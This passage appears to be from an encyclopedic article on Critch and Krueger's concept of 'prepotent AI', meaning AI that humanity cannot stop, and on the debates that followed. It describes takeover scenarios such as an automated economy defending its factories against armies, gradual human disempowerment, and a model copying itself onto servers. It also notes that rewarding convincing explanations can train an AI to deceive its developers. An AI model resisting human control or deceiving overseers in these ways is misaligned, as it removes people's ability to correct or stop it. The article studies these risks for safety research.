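
Human enfeeblement means people become physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them. Later generations might then mismanage dangerous technology they inherited. Critch and Krueger say this could increase every Tier 1 risk except voluntary deployment, though people with poorer judgement would surely also be easier to persuade to release a dangerous system. They suggest tracking physical health, attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills to detect a widespread decline.

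The last condition is that people become unable to discuss extinction from AI properly. Too many false alarms could make the subject seem unreasonable, political parties could adopt opposing positions on it, and researchers could stop sharing ideas they thought too dangerous to publish. Associations with science fiction could also keep people from taking it seriously. Critch and Krueger do not connect this condition to particular Tier 1 types, and they propose no technical research for it. They recommend checking whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly and whether public and expert opinion agree. Poor discussion would undermine several of their other remedies, since an assessment of public algorithms cannot be widely respected if people dismiss the whole subject.

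### An economy that no longer needs people

Critch and Krueger's most developed example begins with economic displacement and ends with an MPAI that nobody set out to build. Idealistic people set up autonomous companies to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Such companies later take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to one another. Eventually they outcompete and replace all human institutions. If a group of these companies can sustain and expand an economy without human workers or customers, people have nothing left to offer or withhold in trade.

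Critch and Krueger say that this machine economy could be prepotent as a whole, even if no single company was. By their definition, people must be unable to stop it even if they all agree to. The loss of trade alone would not meet that definition, because a united humanity that still controlled the world's armies could shut down the mines by force. The economy would become prepotent only when force would also fail, perhaps because the machines could defend their factories or rebuild them faster than people could destroy them.

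After that, human survival would depend on the side effects of the companies' activity. They would use up resources and produce waste, with no commercial reason to keep the air breathable for people who bought and sold nothing. Critch and Krueger expect the result to be hazardous unless the leading companies coordinated to protect the environment and provide, or at least allow, some equivalent of social assistance. Without that coordination, the economy would become an MPAI once people could no longer keep the Earth livable.

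The case counts as uncoordinated development because no person or organization would be responsible for the whole economy. The founders of every company might have tested its software thoroughly, but a test of one mining company would not show what thousands of companies would do together.

### What the types mean for research

Critch and Krueger use the types to explain how particular lines of research could reduce the risk of extinction. Transparency research, which develops ways to inspect how an AI system works, could help developers recognize prepotence or misalignment before they deploy a system. It could also make involuntary deployment less likely by letting a laboratory inspect any AI it relies on for computer security. But the research could backfire if developers reward an AI for explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they are accurate, because this in effect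 trains the AI to deceive them. Better transparency tools might also help engineers build more complex systems, but then fail to work on those that are nearly prepotent.

A second line of research would teach AI systems to report confidence levels that match how often they are right. When a well-calibrated system gives statements a 90% chance of being true, about 90% of them should be true. Critch and Krueger suggest asking such a system how likely a new AI is to be aligned or non-prepotent, which could help with unrecognized prepotence and unrecognized misalignment.

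Calibration alone would not be enough. If 1% of new systems were prepotent, a program that gave every system a 1% chance of being prepotent would be perfectly calibrated but would never single out a dangerous one. Calibration would also be hard to check. Critch and Krueger give the analogy of an investor who distrusts a salesman's claim of 99% certainty, partly because the salesman has no record of past predictions. A program that estimated the chance of prepotence would have the same problem, since nobody has ever deployed a prepotent AI.

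A third proposal is to work out which capacities, such as computing power, data or communication bandwidth, are necessary for a group to develop prepotent AI, and which are sufficient. Governments could then require groups above some threshold to register and accept outside audits, much as American farms face extra rules once they store a certain amount of fuel. Regulators can safely ignore groups with less than a certain amount of computing power if prepotent AI is impossible without that much. If that amount is only sufficient, a group with less might still succeed in some other way.

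To study prepotence without building prepotent systems, Critch and Krueger would begin by measuring how much extra computing power helps AI systems beat humans or other programs at games. They hope this would lead to a theory predicting when one system will dominate another. They also warn that many groups would stay just below any published threshold, as drivers stay close to the speed limit. They connect this research to cooperation between institutions rather than to a particular Tier 1 type. It would help least with uncoordinated development if regulators assessed each group separately, because two groups could each be below the threshold while their combined work produced a prepotent AI.

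### Harms outside the two tiers

The two tiers leave out hazardous technologies, such as bioweapons, that AI might help people make, so an AI that helped design a weapon might contribute to human extinction without appearing in Tier 1. None of the 29 research directions explicitly addresses this danger, although Critch and Krueger think similar principles of safe and ethical oversight could help.

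The focus on extinction also excludes bad futures in which humanity survives, even when they result from risks that the two tiers include. Critch and Krueger call human enfeeblement a serious threat to the value of society, but it belongs in Tier 2 because it might lead to extinction. If people lost most of their abilities and lived on indefinitely in the care of machines, this would not count as a Tier 1 event.

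## How the concept has been taken up and disputed

Many writers on AI risk discuss an AI that humans could not stop, but few call it "prepotent". The word appears mainly in discussions of Critch and Krueger's report, and even there its meaning soon began to shift.

### What readers made of the word

Rohin Shah's summary of the report for the Alignment Newsletter describes a prepotent AI as one that humanity cannot control, whereas Critch and Krueger's test is whether people can stop the transformation. A system that people could steer but not stop would meet their definition but arguably not Shah's. Critch sometimes blurs the difference too. In the podcast interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, he argued against building prepotent AI because once people lose control of the knobs, "we're at risk of the knobs getting set wrong". People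 who could still steer the system would not have lost all control.

Shah also had doubts about the Human Fragility Argument. People make huge changes to the environment but could easily preserve deer habitats if they wanted to, and a generally intelligent AI should find it just as easy to keep humans around. If so, human survival depends mostly on what the AI is trying to do. Shah thought people would probably be fine if developers built systems that tried to do what humanity wants. But if many systems served users in conflict with one another, their combined effect would be more random and so more likely to be deadly. This concedes a lot to Critch, who worries most about many systems interacting.

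*The Need for Better Terminology* raises the question of whether a superintelligence that was not prepotent could still be an existential risk, and suggests that it arguably could not. But people might be able to switch off a superintelligence and still die out because they never agreed to do it.

In a comment on a post sharing *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader discussed the paper's warning about "AI pollution", the build-up of public tools that might combine into something deadly. The reader wondered whether predicting such a combination would require roughly the same knowledge as building it. If so, publishing Critch and Krueger's proposed assessments of public algorithms could be dangerous, because a convincing warning might also explain how to build the combination.

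Other works cite the report without using its central concept. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), a history of the field by Burden and colleagues, cites it once, for a definition of alignment, and never uses the word "prepotent". The history describes researchers turning from vague terms such as "superintelligence" towards concepts based on AI's effects, but it singles out transformative AI rather than prepotent AI.

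A scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano fits poorly with the idea of a "deployment event". In it, AI systems gradually take over law enforcement, manufacturing and the running of companies, and their goals come to outweigh human ones. There is no discrete point at which this becomes irreversible. Critch and Krueger's timeline includes a moment when AI becomes prepotent, but in such a gradual decline people might not be able to date that moment even to the nearest decade.

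The closest parallel is in *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, a 2022 essay for politicians and for scientists in other fields. The essay calls an AI uncontrollable if the AI can get around nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. Like Critch and Krueger, the essay argues that an AI could do this without being superintelligent. But its definition does not require large effects, so a program that nobody could delete from the internet would be uncontrollable even if it did little damage. The essay also assumes that the AI plans towards a goal and understands its own part in the plan, which Critch and Krueger's definition does not require.

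Other writers still connect the idea to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that activating a superintelligent AI before solving alignment would be irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. This idea closely resembles prepotence but applies only to superintelligence.

### Whether to build an unstoppable guardian

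Critch thinks nobody should build a prepotent AI, even as a guardian. According to Shah's summary of the interview in a later Alignment Newsletter, Critch objects both to the risk of a fatal mistake and to letting a single group build a powerful AI and take over the world. Many people would resist such a concentration of power, and the world would then have a single point of failure.

The 2020 report is less absolute. Critch and Krueger suggest that people could perhaps eventually hand control of the Earth to a prepotent AI and survive, if the whole AI research community became deeply engaged in preserving human existence. They also hope that researchers will someday develop systems whose main purpose is existential safety. Such a system need not be unstoppable, since an AI that watched for engineered pandemics, for example, could work even with an off switch.

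The strongest argument for a guardian is that keeping humans in control is dangerous too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity faces a 5% chance of extinction from other threats every century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A guardian that ended all these threats would improve the odds if its own chance of killing everyone was below 40%.

But people could also wait and build a guardian later. If a guardian built today had a 30% chance of being fatal, and a century of research would reduce that to 10%, waiting would be much better. Humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving the century and then a 90% chance of surviving the guardian, or about 86% overall, compared with 70% for building it at once. Building a prepotent AI would also permanently remove the option of not having one. The argument for waiting is weaker if the other threats are severe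 or if research is not making guardians any safer.

### Whether a ban would itself be prepotent

One online commenter found no argument that prepotent AI is decisively more dangerous than AI that people can stop, and suspected that stoppable AI might be more dangerous. A prepotent AI would be harder to turn into a weapon, and people would be less tempted to use it rashly because they could see that the decision could not be undone. The second reason assumes that people recognize their system as prepotent, since otherwise they would have no reason to be more careful.

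The commenter also argued that a treaty making prepotent AI impossible everywhere would itself be a prepotent agent. If so, Critch's position would be self-defeating, because ruling out prepotent AI forever would require creating something equally unstoppable.

An ordinary treaty would not be prepotent, because humanity could repeal it if everyone agreed, however hard that agreement was to reach. A treaty that only humans enforced would also not be an AI system.

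The objection is stronger if machines enforce the ban and nobody can switch them off. An automated system might monitor every chip factory, disable any that broke the rules, and be able to defend itself against all the world's armies. People could not stop such a system, but to be prepotent it would also have to transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has. It probably would not do that if it only kept a few hundred factories from making certain chips, but it might if it watched every computer and overruled every government.

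So a ban could be prepotent, but it would not have to be. For example, the enforcement system could shut down unless governments voted to renew it every five years. A later generation could then let the ban lapse and build a prepotent AI. Critch can accept this because his aim is to keep humans in control, including control over the ban. Enforcement that nobody could undo would be necessary only if the aim were to guarantee that prepotent AI would never exist.

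### One system or many

Critch believes extinction is most likely to come from many systems interacting, partly because of a prediction about markets that he explained in his podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. He thinks companies will solve the alignment of one system with one user because they cannot sell a powerful product that does not do what anybody wants. But nobody is responsible for how all the products affect one another.

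In the interview Critch compared this to a patient who gets a huge medical bill because someone failed to file an authorization form. Either the patient or the doctor's office could have checked, so fixing the problem is nobody's job and it persists. He also thinks that solving alignment for single users will leave less time to solve everything else, because powerful AI will then leave the laboratory and enter the economy. Later in 2020 he scored areas of research out of ten for how much they would help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. He gave one point to teaching AI systems what people prefer, which companies already have reasons to work on, and eight to making AI systems interpretable.

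Shah estimated a roughly 10% chance that AI systems that do not try to do what their users want would cause an existential catastrophe, if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing about it. He was inclined to give a similar figure for the risks from many interacting systems. He disagreed with Critch that the risks from interacting systems are far more likely to cause extinction, because he thought governments, regulators and national security agencies would already be trying to prevent anything that could plausibly kill everyone.

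Shah also thought that humanity had usually dealt with such problems through laws and institutions, without much technical research. He expected an extra hour of technical work to achieve more on aligning single systems than on these problems. But he estimated that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, was already putting ten to a hundred times more effort into aligning single systems. He was unsure which to recommend to a computer scientist.

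Krueger disagreed with Critch too. In a comment on the newsletter, he wrote that economic incentives would not lead companies to solve alignment for single systems "well-enough, soon enough". Shah replied that his 10% came from this concern. Companies might have good reason to fix the failures that customers notice but still sell systems with flaws that appear only in rare or extreme conditions.

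Krueger and Shah then discussed in the comments whether institutions could keep up. Krueger suggested imagining that everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah roughly agreed that this would go badly but did not find it persuasive, since his optimism assumed no sudden jump of that size. The 2020 report's version is harder to dismiss because half of humanity becomes a thousand times faster over ten years. Shah pointed out that American institutions provide water and electricity, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear war. When Krueger brought up climate change, Shah accepted it as a point against his position.

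The experiment with teams of agents writing intensive-care software gives some support to Critch, and the inflated scores in Epoch AI's test give some to Krueger. Neither result shows how well governments would respond to an extinction-scale danger, which is Shah and Critch's main disagreement.

### Critch's later work on many systems

In March 2021, Critch published the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that would continue in much the same way whichever people, companies or machines carried it out. Competition to automate is an example. If one company refuses to replace its managers with AI, a rival that automates may take its customers, and the industry becomes automated anyway.

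The post tells the story of a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another, a more detailed version of the machine economy in the 2020 report. People eventually realize that the companies' objectives threaten human survival. By then the companies' facilities are so widespread, so well defended and so closely tied to basic human needs that people cannot stop them.

The production web is prepotent by the end of the story. But a robust agent-agnostic process need not be, because it may continue only while people compete. Such a process would end if everyone agreed to stop automating, whereas a prepotent system would continue even then. The concept of a robust agent-agnostic process therefore covers failures of coordination that prepotence leaves out. It also explains why replacing one reckless company might achieve very little.

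In 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI, published a new classification, *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*. It sorts risks by who is responsible for them and whether those people acted together and deliberately. Most of its six types clearly derive from categories in the 2020 decision tree. Uncoordinated development becomes "diffusion of responsibility". Unrecognized prepotence becomes AI whose impact is bigger than its makers expected, and unrecognized misalignment becomes AI whose impact is worse than they expected. Voluntary deployment splits into wilful indifference, use by criminals and use by states. Involuntary deployment is no longer a separate type, and a laboratory leak now counts as a bigger impact than expected.

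The 2023 types cover large-scale harm to society, whether or not it threatens extinction and whether or not people could reverse it, so they do not depend on prepotence. A surprisingly addictive app can belong in the same category as a system that takes over the Earth. This makes the taxonomy more useful to regulators, who deal with many harms far short of extinction. But the main purpose of the older concept was to identify mistakes that society could not learn from and correct, and the taxonomy no longer separates these from other mistakes.

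### Disempowerment and loss of control

Krueger's later work also turned to gradual change. In January 2025 he and five co-authors, led by Jan Kulveit, published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, voters and consumers have less leverage, and losing influence in one area makes losses in others worse. For example, companies that no longer need human workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and the resulting laws may speed up automation.

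The paper argues that the loss could become "effectively irreversible" and counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, which is broader than the 2020 report's focus on extinction. It also doesn't require that humanity be unable to stop AI, since citizens who had lost their economic power might still be able to shut it down if they all acted together. The paper is largely about why institutions would stop helping them do so.

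Official discussions tend to use the term "loss of control". In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined this as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system could meet this definition without transforming the world. For example, a model that copied itself onto thousands of servers might be out of control while only stealing computing time.

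The definition also omits unanimity. Even if a united humanity could regain control, people might have no clear path to doing so because they did not know how or because governments would not cooperate. Conversely, deploying a prepotent AI might not count as a loss of control if its owners could still direct it.

### What Critch and Krueger want now

Krueger now campaigns to stop the development of such systems. He spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger has since called many of the methods for managing AI risk "silly". He believes human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. His organization, Evitable, wants an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on AI development, and he has suggested that the most robust way to end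 the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

In a study published in October 2026, Krueger and researchers from Berkeley and elsewhere concluded that a worldwide pause in training the most advanced AI is feasible. They proposed replacing the chips that companies use for training with chips that can run existing models but cannot train new ones. This would block the path to prepotent AI, but a united humanity could still reverse the ban by making training chips again, although rebuilding the factories might take years. That delay is useful because it would prevent a government that changed its mind from resuming training immediately.

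Critch has put more emphasis on the kind of economy AI will create. In an October 2024 essay about his decision to work on AI for health care, he warned of "extinction by industrial dehumanization", in which industries gradually stop needing people and stop providing for them. He thinks health care is one industry that could counteract this, because its purpose is to look after human bodies. A large health industry would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, though only while they, or someone acting for them, could pay.
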